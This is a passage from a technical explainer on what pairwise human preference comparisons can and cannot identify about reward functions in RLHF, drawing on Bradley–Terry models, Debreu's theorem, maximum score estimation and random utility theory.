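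In the chatbot example, a correctness weight of 1.0 and a length weight of 0.005 imply that judges value a correct answer as much as 200 extra words. A developer would take that ratio as a warning, because a wrong answer could score higher than a correct one by being more than 200 words longer, though the ratio does not measure whether either answer is good.

Ratios of weights also help when comparing people, because noisier judges have smaller fitted rewards. Hess and Train (2017) explain that weights are likewise smaller for people whose choices depend heavily on factors outside the model. If one judge's weights on correctness and length are both half as large as another's, the two judges trade correctness against length at the same rate.

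The ratio of two weights can be recovered only if the data identify each weight separately. If correct answers are always 100 words longer than incorrect ones, the ratio of correctness to length is unknown. The estimated ratio is also unreliable when the weight in the denominator could be close to zero, and Carson and Czajkowski (2019) show that its standard error is then undefined. If judges hardly care about length, the estimated number of words that offsets an error could be enormous or even negative, and small changes in the data would change it a lot.

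### Coverage and connectivity

Identification also depends on which responses judges compare. When each response has its own reward and no features link the responses, the comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each response and a line between any two that judges have compared. If the lines connect all the points, the comparisons identify every reward difference. If the points form separate groups, adding a constant to every reward in one group doesn't change the prediction for any pair that judges have compared.

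*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of a dataset in which judges compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. Suppose the fitted rewards are 3 and 1 for two poems and 2 and 0 for two programs. Adding 5 to both programs' rewards would fit the data just as well, so the scores don't show whether the better poem is better than the better program. The paper's method uses response times and other signals of how strongly judges prefer one response, but it has the same limitation when judges never compare across domains.

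Ordinary RLHF data are even more fragmented, because each prompt forms its own group. A reward model can learn something general from these data only because responses to different prompts share features. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) gives a joint condition on features and comparisons that makes the weights identifiable even when the comparisons form disconnected groups. For example, if poems vary in length, comparisons of poems alone can identify a length weight.

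Applying that weight to code assumes that judges value length the same way in poems and programs, but they might like long poems and short programs. The analyst can test this assumption by adding a separate length weight for code, which requires code samples of different lengths. A model with no constant for the type of text will also produce a reward difference between a poem and a program. No judge has compared the two, so that difference depends on the assumption that the recorded features account for everything that makes one better than the other.

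Combining weights from different domains raises the same problem of units as adding separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the weight on rhyme comes from comparisons of poems and the weight on correctness comes from noisier comparisons of code, the weight on correctness may be too small relative to the weight on rhyme. The reward model might then give a higher score to a broken program that prints good rhymes than to a working one that prints poor rhymes. Comparisons in which both features vary would measure the trade-off directly.

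Even when the comparisons connect all the responses, a finite sample may not give a usable estimate. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) proves that, once the zero point is fixed, the Bradley–Terry estimate exists and is unique exactly when a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. If one response wins all its comparisons, no chain leads to it, and the fit keeps improving as its estimated reward grows without limit. The same can happen to a feature weight. Small and Verhoef describe a sample in which every high-income household owns a car, so the estimated effect of high income on car ownership has no upper limit. A larger sample would solve the problem, since 1.5% of the highest-income US households owned no car in 2001.

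This is common in RLHF, where judges often see each pair only once. Kaufmann and colleagues note that without some restraint, fitting such labels could push reward differences toward infinity. In practice, neural networks tend to give similar responses similar rewards, which keeps the differences finite. The size of a trained model's reward differences therefore depends on the network and its training as well as the judges' choices.

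### Attributes that nobody recorded

The rank condition applies only to the features in the model. Suppose judges value correctness at 1.0 and citations at 0.5, every correct answer contains citations, and no wrong answer does. An analyst who records both features will see that their columns are identical, so their weights cannot be identified separately. An analyst who records only correctness will find that the rank condition holds and will estimate a correctness weight of 1.5 instead of 1.0. Nothing in the data would reveal this error, which would appear only when the chatbot started to write correct answers without citations or wrong answers with them.

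Economists have studied this problem closely because it often arises with prices. A car with an attractive design is likely to cost more, so if the analyst does not record design, a simple model will underestimate how much buyers dislike high prices. In *Nonparametric Identification of Multinomial Choice Demand Models with Heterogeneous Consumers*, Berry and Haile (2009) prove that sufficiently rich data can separate the effects of price and unrecorded quality. Their proof does not assume logistic choice probabilities or a linear utility function.

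The argument begins within a single market, where all buyers face the same products with the same unrecorded qualities. Some observed variables differ between buyers, such as the distance from each patient's home to each hospital. If these variables range widely enough, a condition economists call large support, the resulting changes in choices reveal the distribution of utilities in that market. The next step is to compare markets, which differ in both prices and unrecorded qualities. To separate the effects of the two, the analyst needs an instrument, a variable that affects prices but is unrelated to unrecorded quality. A change in a producer's costs might qualify.

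Observed variables rarely vary enough to push choice probabilities to zero or one. Berry and Haile therefore also prove a result under a weaker condition, that some common set of choice probabilities can occur in every market. This is enough to identify demand (how choice probabilities respond to the products' characteristics), but not the full distribution of utilities. Demand is enough to answer many practical questions, such as how a price rise would affect sales.

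A randomly assigned instruction telling the chatbot to write a short or a long answer could serve as an instrument for response length. But the instruction must affect judges' choices only through length, and a chatbot told to be brief may also leave out examples and warnings. The estimate would then combine the effects of all three.

### Randomised and controlled response pairs

AI developers have an advantage over economists here because they can select which responses human judges compare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse this selection using causal inference, treating the prompt and the two responses as the treatment and the judge's choice as the outcome. They aim to predict preferences between responses that no judge has seen.

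They give assumptions that together make this possible. The features must capture everything about the text that affects the reward. Every combination of features must have some chance of appearing in the data, a condition they call latent positivity. Which texts people see must be unrelated to their preferences. Latent positivity is stronger than the rank condition because it does not assume that the reward is a weighted sum. If the reward is a weighted sum, a correctness weight learned from short answers also applies to long ones. Without that assumption, judges have to see both short and long answers.

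The assumption about who sees which texts can fail when people write their own prompts. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do. A reward model trained on these choices could score medical answers higher for containing jargon, whoever the user is. Randomly assigning prompts and responses to a representative group of judges would prevent this.

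Random assignment leaves the features of the responses correlated. Complete answers tend to be long, so randomly chosen judges would still see few answers that are both complete and short. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore also recommend generating pairs of responses that differ in a single feature. Each such pair gives a row of D with only one nonzero entry, and dividing the log-odds of the judges' choices by that entry gives the feature's weight. One such pair for each feature is enough to satisfy the rank condition.

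If a feature's effect depends on the other features, no single weight describes it. For this case, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt the average marginal component effect, a measure from research on text. It is the probability that judges choose a response with the feature over one without it, with all other features equal, averaged over the possible values of those features. The result depends on how the analyst weights the average. Jargon might have a positive effect in a dataset of mostly expert questions and a negative effect in one of mostly beginners' questions.

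The main practical difficulty is writing responses that differ in only one way. Correcting an error usually changes a response's length, and making an answer friendlier may make it sound less certain. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest also asking judges to explain their choices, which could reveal features the developers had not thought to control.

### When the features are learned

In most reward models, the features are the numbers in an embedding, which a neural network computes from the prompt and response, rather than a list of named attributes. The final layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers. According to Liu and colleagues, the embedding has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B. With 5,000 comparisons, the matrix D has at most 5,000 independent rows, so at least 3,192 directions of the larger model's final-layer weights would be undetermined. If the embedding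 stays fixed, more varied comparisons can reduce the number of undetermined directions.

Training usually changes the embedding too, which creates an ambiguity that no amount of data can remove. Suppose that a network's embedding consists of correctness c and length l, measured in hundreds of words, with weights of 1 and 0.5. Another network might encode the same information as c + l and c − l. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, it would give every response the same reward:

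0.75(c + l) + 0.25(c − l) = c + 0.5l

The ratio of the weights is now 3 instead of 2, and neither weight applies to correctness alone or length alone. Ratios of weights are therefore meaningful only when the features are fixed in advance. Assuming that most weights are zero does not solve this problem, because a reward that depends on one number in the first embedding depends on two in the second.

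A related condition applies when developers train a policy directly with DPO instead of fitting a separate reward model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) replaces the feature difference with the gradient of a pair's predicted log-odds with respect to the policy's parameters. Comparisons provide no information about parameter changes that leave the log-odds of every compared pair the same.

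Learned embeddings also determine which responses a reward model can tell apart. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies what happens when judges disagree, using an example with three responses to one prompt. Across all judges, the first response beats the second two thirds of the time, the second beats the third two thirds of the time, and the third beats the first two thirds of the time. No reward function can fit this cycle, because reward differences around a cycle always add up to zero, while the three log-odds are each log 2 and add up to about 2.08.

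An embedding that cannot distinguish the first response from the third hides the cycle. It gives the two responses the same reward and predicts a 50% chance for each, when the true chance that the first wins is one third. A finer embedding can distinguish all three but exposes preferences that no reward can reproduce. Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss, the amount by which a reward model's predictions fall short of the best possible, is always the sum of two parts:

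- The embedding loss measures the information lost when the embedding treats different responses as the same.
- The agreement cost measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any single reward function.

Making an embedding finer cannot increase the embedding loss, but it also cannot reduce a lower bound on the agreement cost. Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and on people's preferences for jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

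A richer embedding need not make a reward model worse, despite that last result. If a finer embedding contains all the information in a coarser one, the final layer can ignore the additional detail and give the same rewards as before. With unlimited data and no restriction on the final layer, the lowest achievable total therefore cannot rise. In the three-response example, the best reward function under either embedding gives all three responses the same reward, and the excess loss is 0.057 per comparison. The finer embedding only turns embedding loss into agreement cost. Any rise in the total must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting or the theorem's limit on the size of reward differences.

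Dong and colleagues also examine repeated training, in which each round makes high-reward responses more common and then refits the embedding and the reward. They find that neither part of the loss is guaranteed to shrink, and that the process can settle only when every response in the data has the same reward. Their update rule omits RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. With that penalty, training could settle while the rewards still differed.

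Changing one attribute of a response and observing how the score changes is a more useful way to interpret a neural reward model than inspecting its weights, because the test does not depend on how the network encodes the attribute. The test shows what the model rewards, which may not be what the judges valued. If correct answers in the training data were always 100 words longer, a model that gives higher scores to longer answers could have learned to do so from judges who cared only about correctness.

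## What is proved when the noise distribution is unknown

Most of the results so far assume that the analyst knows the link function. But nobody observes the distribution of a judge's errors, and the choice of link affects more than the unit of the reward. Under the logistic link, an answer that wins 99% of its comparisons leads by 4.6 times as much as one that wins 73%. Under a link based on the normal distribution, the ratio is only 3.8. So some of the measured strength of preference comes from the assumed link rather than from the judges. In the 1950s, economists began to study how much choices reveal without assuming a particular link.

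### Why errors carry information

The choices of a judge who never errs reveal only a ranking. For much of the twentieth century, economists thought this was true of choice in general, a doctrine that Baccelli and Mongin (2016) call ordinalism in *Choice-based cardinal utility*. In 1935, for example, R. G. D. Allen wrote that an assumption about the intensity of preferences "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice". He thought only introspection or direct questions could support it.

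This argument assumes that people choose consistently. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, started from the observation that people often do not, even when the options and circumstances seem the same. They borrowed an idea from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations, where researchers since Gustav Fechner had built scales of sensation from how often people notice a difference. Applied to choice, this means that if someone picks a over b as often as c over d, the two utility differences are equal, so inconsistent choices reveal more about utility than perfectly consistent ones would.

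The idea fails for choices that people always make the same way. A person will always take six cents over five cents, and $500 over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so the extra cent would have to be worth as much as the $500, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". They therefore limited their theory to sets of options in which no option is always chosen over another.

### Debreu's theorem

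The idea can be written as a condition on a utility function u, where P(a, b) is the probability of choosing a over b:

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

The choice probability must rise with the utility difference, but the shape of the link remains open. In 1958 the economist Gerard Debreu proved, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, that two conditions on the probabilities guarantee such a function. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, gives a modern statement of them:

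- The quadruple condition requires that P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d).
- Solvability requires the options to be rich. If a beats b with a probability of at least π and beats c with a probability of at most π, there must be some option e that a beats with a probability of exactly π.

Under these conditions utility is unique up to location and scale, so the data determine the relative sizes of all the utility differences.

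A construction shows how this is possible without a known link. We can give the best option, a, a utility of 1 and the worst option, c, a utility of 0, then look for an option e such that a beats e exactly as often as e beats c. Equal probabilities mean equal differences in utility, so e has a utility of 0.5. The same step between e and c gives an option with a utility of 0.25, and ten rounds of halving divide the scale into 1,024 equal parts. We can then place any other option on the scale by seeing which of the options marking these divisions it beats more than half the time.

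The construction also reveals the link. Suppose a beats c 88.1% of the time. A logistic link predicts that a beats the midpoint e 73.1% of the time, whereas a straight-line link predicts 69.1%. The observed frequency shows which link, if either, is right.

The quadruple condition follows from the model, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) can be rearranged as u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). It can fail even for judges who rank everything consistently. Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, constructs an example in which four of the options have these probabilities:

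| Pair | Probability that the first option wins |
|---|---|
| A over B | 56.25% |
| C over D | 56.25% |
| A over C | 75% |
| B over D | 83.5% |

The first two rows imply that the gap from A to B equals the gap from C to D. Adding the gap from B to C to each side makes the gap from A to C equal to the gap from B to D, so the last two probabilities should also be equal. They are not, so no link of any shape fits these choices. Data can therefore reject the model even without the logistic assumption.

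Debreu's theorem assumes that probabilities reflect differences in utility, which choices cannot test. Suppose that utilities of 0, 1 and 2 fit the data. If we replace each utility u with exp(u), the values become 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which are no longer equally spaced but fit the same choices if probabilities depend on ratios instead of differences. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility function relatively cardinal if its uniqueness holds only for a given form of representation, and Debreu's result fits this description. We can infer how strong preferences are from errors only if we accept that equal differences in utility produce equal error rates.

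### Why a few options are not enough

The richness condition matters in practice. Suppose that judges compare just three answers, and that a beats b 70% of the time, b beats c 60% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. If a has a utility of 1 and c a utility of 0, the data require only that the gap from a to b be larger than the gap from b to c. The utility of b could be anything between 0 and 0.5:

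| Utility of b | Gap from a to b | Gap from b to c | Ratio of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.04 |

Each row fits the three probabilities exactly, because some rising curve passes through 60% at the smaller gap, 70% at the larger gap and 80% at a gap of 1. More comparisons of the same three answers would not narrow the range. Davidson and Marschak likewise note that with three options the utility of the middle one can take a range of values.

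The Bradley–Terry model nearly fits these data. It implies that a beats c 77.8% of the time, instead of the observed 80%, and it puts b about a third of the way up the scale. An analyst might report b's position as a finding, although it comes almost entirely from the logistic curve.

Additional options narrow the range. If judges also compare b with an answer whose utility is known to be 0.25, and b wins more than half the time, the utility of b must lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further comparison with an answer at the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range. Experiments often use wagers partly because sums of money can be varied this finely. To do the same for a single prompt, developers would need many responses of gradually increasing quality and repeated judgements of each pair, and ordinary RLHF datasets contain neither.

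### Maximum score

Charles Manski proposed a method in 1975 that assumes even less about the noise. Kallus (2025) explains in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that the distribution of the noise may vary with the prompt and both responses, provided that its median is always zero. This means the better response only has to win more than half the time. The method, known as maximum score, chooses the reward function that correctly predicts the winner of the most comparisons.

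If the reward is a weighted sum of features, majority choices can identify the weights up to scale. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1.0 and each extra word 0.005. A correct answer will then usually beat a wrong answer that is 150 words longer, and usually lose to one that is 250 words longer. The majority switches at 200 words, which is the ratio of the two weights. This switching point does not depend on the link or on whether judges are noisier on some prompts than on others. To find it, the analyst needs pairs whose lengths differ by close to 200 words. If the data contain only differences of 150 and 250 words, the ratio could be anywhere between them.

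For flexible rewards, such as neural networks, the method identifies only a ranking of the responses to each prompt, because all reward functions that pick the same winner in every pair have the same score. Kallus notes that training on such a reward would still be valuable, because the policy would follow a reward that orders responses correctly, but that policy could differ from the best policy under the true reward.

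Assuming less about the noise also requires more data. For weighted sums, the error of the maximum score estimate shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons. Standard estimators need only four times as many.

### One unknown link for all prompts

Kallus makes an assumption between these extremes. The link can have any rising shape, but it must be the same for every prompt and every pair of responses, so comparisons on different prompts all provide information about the same curve.

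He starts from the policy that earns the highest average reward within a fixed distance of the reference policy. When the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this policy has the same form as the exact solution behind DPO. The reward difference between two responses is therefore a positive multiple of the difference in log(π/π_ref), because the term that depends only on the prompt cancels, as in DPO. The multiple is unknown, but the link is also unknown and can absorb it. The probability that one response beats another then depends on the prompt and the responses through a single number, the difference in log(π/π_ref), which econometricians call a single-index model.

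When the link is unknown, we can read only the order of the reward differences directly from the choice probabilities. Suppose two reward functions, each with its own link, both fit unlimited data. If one assigns a pair of responses a difference of t, the other must assign it m(t), where m is an increasing function. To recover the reward, we have to show that m can only multiply t by a constant.

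A third response makes this possible, because reward differences add up. Let u be the difference between responses 1 and 2, and v the difference between responses 2 and 3. The difference between responses 1 and 3 is then u + v. The same holds for the other reward function, so m must satisfy:

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Setting v equal to u gives m(2u) = 2m(u), and repeating the step gives m(nu) = n · m(u) for any whole number n. So m(u/n) = m(u)/n, which means m multiplies all fractions of u by the same factor. Because m never falls, the same factor applies between those fractions, and m(u) = a · u for some constant a. The two reward functions therefore differ only by one scale factor and a constant for each prompt.

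A third response to the same prompt rules out distortions of the reward differences such as cubing. Suppose the differences between successive responses are 1 and 1, so the total is 2. Cubing them gives 1, 1 and 8, but the last number must be the sum of the other two. With only two responses to each prompt, there is no such sum to check. Differences of 1 on one prompt and 2 on another could then just as well be 1 and 8, so the analyst would not know how much larger the second difference is.

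The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The probability of choosing a response depends only on the reward difference, through one rising link that all prompts share.
- There are at least three possible responses, and the comparisons are rich. They must include differences of every size up to some maximum, and for each of these there must be cases in which a third response extends the difference by any small amount.
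- The comparisons cover every pair of responses that the reference policy could produce. Drawing both responses independently from that policy ensures this.
- The reward differences are bounded.

Debreu's theorem requires a rich set of options for one judge facing one kind of choice. Here, each prompt may have only a few responses, as long as the prompts together supply reward differences of every size. This works only because all prompts share the same link, so a choice probability of 73% corresponds to the same reward difference on every prompt.

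The shared link also makes up for the lack of repeated judgements, because the share of wins can be estimated from different pairs with similar reward differences. One of Kallus's three training methods sorts all the comparisons by the reward difference that a candidate policy implies and fits a rising curve to the share of wins. It then adjusts the policy to improve the fit. In simulations, the method kept working when the true link was far from logistic.

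The unknown scale factor does not affect the final policy, because the policy's distance from the reference policy has a fixed limit. If all the rewards double, the penalty weight that keeps the policy within the limit doubles too, so the same policy remains best. Under these assumptions, developers can find the best policy without knowing the link.

### An impossibility theorem for ordinal labels

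Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They consider a developer who must choose among a set of feasible models using labels that record which of two responses to a prompt is better. They prove that no algorithm can always select the model the developer most prefers, however many labels it has.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. The first model gives the better response to prompt 1, and the second model gives the better response to prompt 2. Now imagine two developers who agree on which response is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more:

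| | Gain from the better response to prompt 1 | Gain from the better response to prompt 2 | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 5 | 1 | First |
| Developer B | 1 | 5 | Second |

Both developers produce the same labels. An algorithm that uses only the labels must return the same model for both, so that model is wrong for one of them.

The argument depends on a trade-off between prompts, because if one feasible model gave the best response to every prompt, labels would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum checked whether such trade-offs arise in practice by tracking 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO training run. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts was higher than at the start.

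The two theorems are compatible because they concern different data. In the impossibility theorem, the label is always the better response, so asking again would produce the same label and there are no choice frequencies to learn from. In Kallus's model, judges make errors, but fewer when the difference between the responses is larger. If the two developers' errors followed a logistic link, developer A would choose the better response 99.3% of the time on prompt 1 and 73.1% on prompt 2. These figures would be reversed for developer B, so the two datasets would differ and the impossibility proof would no longer work.

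Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all models the same way exactly when they differ only by one positive scale factor and a constant for each prompt. Kallus's theorem identifies the reward function up to these same differences. Comparisons can therefore determine which model is best under his assumptions, but they may not without a shared link.

Whitfill and Slocum also apply their conclusion to RLHF and DPO, and give two further reasons. The first is that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which is not enough to estimate how often one response would beat the other. Pooling comparisons across prompts solves this problem if the prompts share the same link function.

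Their other reason is harder to answer. Suppose the answers in one pair differ only in that one has an obvious spelling error, while in a second pair one answer gives accurate health information and the other is dangerously wrong. Judges would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, but the improvement in the second matters far more. The same problem arose with the six cents and the $500. With unlimited data, an analyst could distinguish a win rate of 99.9% from one of 99.999%, but there is little reason to think that such small differences in error rates measure importance.

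The spelling example also casts doubt on the shared link, because a spelling error is easy to notice and judges may rarely err even though the difference in reward is small. Ryan describes a similar weakness in models based on utility differences. When one option is plainly at least as good as another in every respect, people rarely choose the worse one, even when the difference in utility is small. Error rates therefore depend on how easy the comparison is as well as on the size of the difference.

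### When noise differs between prompts

Differences in noise between prompts can be added to the Bradley–Terry model. Let s(x) be the amount of noise on prompt x, relative to the standard Gumbel distribution:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / s(x)))

Only the ratio of the reward difference to the noise affects the choices:

| Prompt | True reward difference | Noise | Probability that the better response wins | Difference fitted with noise of 1 |
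|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 4 | 2 | 0.881 | 2 |
| Film | 2 | 1 | 0.881 | 2 |
| Legal | 4 | 4 | 0.731 | 1 |

The medical improvement is worth twice as much as the film improvement, but the data for the two are identical. The legal improvement is also worth twice as much as the film improvement, but its fitted value is only half as large. A developer who used the fitted values to decide between the legal and film improvements would choose the wrong one.

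In general, we can multiply the rewards and the noise for any prompt by the same positive number without changing a single probability. Each prompt then has its own unknown unit as well as its own unknown constant. This ambiguity remains even if the analyst knows that the noise has a logistic shape, so learning the shape of the link does not remove it. What matters for trade-offs between prompts is whether the amount of noise is the same:

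| Assumption about judges' errors | What comparisons identify within a prompt | Are trade-offs between prompts identified? |
|---|---|---|
| Judges never err | Ranking | No |
| The better response wins more than half the time | Ranking | No |
| Each prompt has its own link, and its responses are rich | Relative sizes of reward differences | No |
| All prompts share one link, and the comparisons are rich | Relative sizes of reward differences | Yes |

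Picking the best of several responses to one prompt is safe in every row, but training a policy is not, because the noise acts like a change in the penalty weight. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two medical responses a probability of 50%, and the penalty weight is 2. The best policy chooses the better response 88% of the time under the true reward difference of 4, but only 73% of the time under the fitted difference of 2. Training still moves the policy in the right direction on every prompt, but too little where judges were noisy and too much where they were consistent.

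The analyst can recover the trade-offs from features if their weights are the same on every prompt. In the maximum score example, a correct answer was worth 200 extra words whatever the noise. If that holds for both medical and film questions, both sets of rewards can be measured in extra words. But the assumption rules out the possibility that worried Whitfill and Slocum, that correctness might matter more in medicine. If the analyst gives medical questions their own weights for every feature, the unit for medical questions is again unknown.

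Comparisons between prompts can determine the missing constant and unit. If comparisons within each prompt have already determined the relative sizes of its reward differences, two matches between the prompts are enough. For instance, suppose judges are evenly split between the best film answer and the best medical answer, and also between the worst film answer and a medical answer halfway up the medical scale. The medical scale must then be twice as long as the film scale. This requires judges to split evenly when two answers are equally valuable, but the noise can differ across prompts.

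In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2025) propose having judges compare whole batches of responses. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy and samples batches from the old and new versions, and judges then say which batch is better. If most of the verdicts favour the new version, the policy moves in the direction of the change, and otherwise it moves in the opposite direction. The algorithm uses only the sign of the difference, so it works even when the link is unknown. Assuming that the link is smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing, Zhang and Ying prove that the algorithm converges to a policy that small changes no longer improve, up to an error that depends partly on the batch size.

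If each batch covers many prompts, the judges make the trade-offs between prompts themselves. Larger batches represent a policy's average reward more accurately, but Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may struggle to judge them as a whole. Under their bound, each batch needs about four times as many responses to halve the smallest difference that judges can reliably detect. Whitfill and Slocum instead ask people how much they would pay for an improvement, which measures its size directly.

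### When noise differs between datasets

The same ambiguity arises when developers combine data from different groups of judges. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere analysed it for marketing researchers in 1993, in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*. A fitted weight is the true weight divided by the scale of the noise, so two groups with the same values can produce different fitted weights if one group's choices are noisier.

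Suppose we estimate weights of 1.0 on correctness and 0.5 on each extra hundred words from experts' choices, and weights of 0.5 and 0.25 from crowd workers' choices. The crowd workers may have the same values as the experts and make noisier choices, or they may be equally consistent and care half as much about both features. No number of comparisons within each group can distinguish these explanations. In either case, if experts label the medical prompts and crowd workers label the film prompts, training will put more pressure on the medical answers.

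Swait and Louviere proposed first testing whether the two sets of weights are the same apart from a common factor. If they are, the analyst can pool the datasets and estimate the noise of one relative to the other, assuming the groups share the same values. If the crowd workers' weights were 0.5 and 0.5, a difference in noise could not explain why the ratio of the weights was 1 in their group and 2 in the other, so the groups would have to differ in what they value.

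## What is proved when annotators differ

The results so far concern one judge, or many judges who share a reward function. RLHF datasets pool the choices of many people, who may want different things from a chatbot. A developer might want to know how preferences are distributed among those people, or only how good each response is for them on average, but anonymous pairwise comparisons generally determine neither.

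### Preferences as a distribution over rankings

The most general random utility model assumes nothing about features or the shape of the noise. It describes a population by the share of people who hold each possible ranking of the options, and each person chooses the highest-ranked option on offer. Suppose an analyst knows how often people choose each option from every possible set, not just from pairs. *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) reviews what these frequencies reveal. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak showed around 1960 that the frequencies determine the share of people holding each ranking if there are at most three options. In 1998 Peter Fishburn gave an example with four options in which they do not.

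Fishburn's example works for two correct answers and two wrong ones, each pair with a short and a long version. Here are two populations, each split evenly between two rankings:

| | First half's ranking | Second half's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | Short correct, long correct, short wrong, long wrong | Long correct, short correct, long wrong, short wrong |
| Population 2 | Short correct, long correct, long wrong, short wrong | Long correct, short correct, short wrong, long wrong |

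Everyone in population 1 consistently prefers one length, short or long, and nobody in population 2 does, yet both populations make the same choices from every set. Everyone picks a correct answer if the set contains one. Each population splits evenly between the two correct answers if both are available, and between the two wrong answers if those are the only options. The two populations have no ranking in common, so the data do not even show which rankings people hold.

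The choices show what share of people prefer the short version among correct answers and what share prefer it among wrong ones, but not how much these two groups overlap. If the shares were 70% and 60%, the share of people who prefer the short version in both cases could be anything from 30% to 60%.

Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that the data determine exactly the following shares: for any option and any set of other options, the share of people who rank precisely that set above the option. Turansick uses this result to test whether the distribution of rankings is unique. He represents the shares as flows through a network, in which each ranking is a path that removes one option at a time, starting with the best. If two paths meet and later separate, the flows do not show which route into the meeting point continues along which route out. The distribution is therefore unique exactly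 when no two of the rankings that people hold place the same options at the top in different orders and also order the remaining options differently.

This structure needs at least two options above the dividing line and two below it, so it cannot occur with only three options. With four or more, it is hard to avoid. The logit model gives every ranking a positive probability, so Turansick's test implies that, with four or more options, other distributions over rankings always produce the same choice probabilities.

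Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, prove that two distributions predict the same choices exactly when a finite sequence of swaps leads from one to the other. In each swap, two rankings with the structure above exchange their lower parts, and equal shares of people move from the old pair of rankings to the new pair. One such swap turns population 1 into population 2.

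Four options can be ranked in 24 ways. The shares of people who hold each ranking must sum to one, which leaves 23 unknowns, but choices from every pair, every triple and the full set supply only 17 independent numbers. In *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, Chambers and Turansick (2025) prove that a model that restricts which rankings people may hold can be identified only if it allows at most (n − 2) · 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 of them, where n is the number of options. The limit is 18 of the 24 rankings for four options and 50 of 120 for five. With nine options, the model must rule out more than 99.5% of all rankings.

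Some restrictions of this kind are plausible. Economists sometimes assume that people can be placed along a line so that the preference between any two options switches at most once from one end to the other. If the line runs from people who like long answers to people who like short ones, population 1 satisfies the assumption but population 2 does not. For choices between gambles, *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) cites Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2006 theorem that the distribution is unique if everyone maximises expected utility.

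### What a third option adds

Ordinary RLHF data contain only pairs, and these are not enough even for three options. Let abc stand for the ranking with a first and c last. One population is split evenly between abc and cba, and another between bca and acb:

| Choice offered | Half abc, half cba | Half bca, half acb |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | 50% each | 50% each |
| b or c | 50% each | 50% each |
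| a or c | 50% each | 50% each |
| a, b or c | a 50%, b 0%, c 50% | a 50%, b 50%, c 0% |

In the first population, b is everyone's second choice, while in the second it is the favourite of half the people and the last choice of the others. A developer who had to give everyone the same response would want to know which population they had, but couldn't tell from the pairs.

The three-way choice settles the matter because it shows what happens when an option is removed. People who choose b over c hold one of the rankings abc, bac and bca. Those who choose b when a is also available hold bac or bca. Subtracting the second share from the first leaves the share of people with the ranking abc:

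Share with abc = P(b chosen from b and c) − P(b chosen from a, b and c)

This share is 50% − 0% = 50% in the first population and 50% − 50% = 0% in the second. The same subtraction gives the shares of the other five rankings. A different group of people can answer each question, as long as all the groups come from the same population.

If annotators rank all the responses instead of picking one, the analyst can count the rankings, however many responses there are. The counts would differ between Fishburn's two populations. But they would still mix lasting differences between people with momentary errors, because one person might give a different ranking the next day.

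Three-way choices also help when the analyst describes preferences by weights on features. Suppose each annotator has their own weights and chooses according to the logit formula. The share of annotators who choose a response is then the average of their logit probabilities. Economists call this model the mixed logit, or random coefficients logit, and use it widely to model differences in taste.

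Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that one pairwise choice per person does not identify the distribution of weights. If half the population has some set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, the two groups' probabilities of choosing a given response sum to one on every pair, so each response wins 50% of the time. The win rates are the same whether the groups disagree mildly or strongly.

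Suppose that the only feature is length, with values of −1, 0 and 1 for a short, a medium and a long response:

| Length weights in the two halves | Every pair | Share choosing the medium response from all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 50% each | 33% |
| 1 and −1 | 50% each | 24% |
| 2 and −2 | 50% each | 12% |

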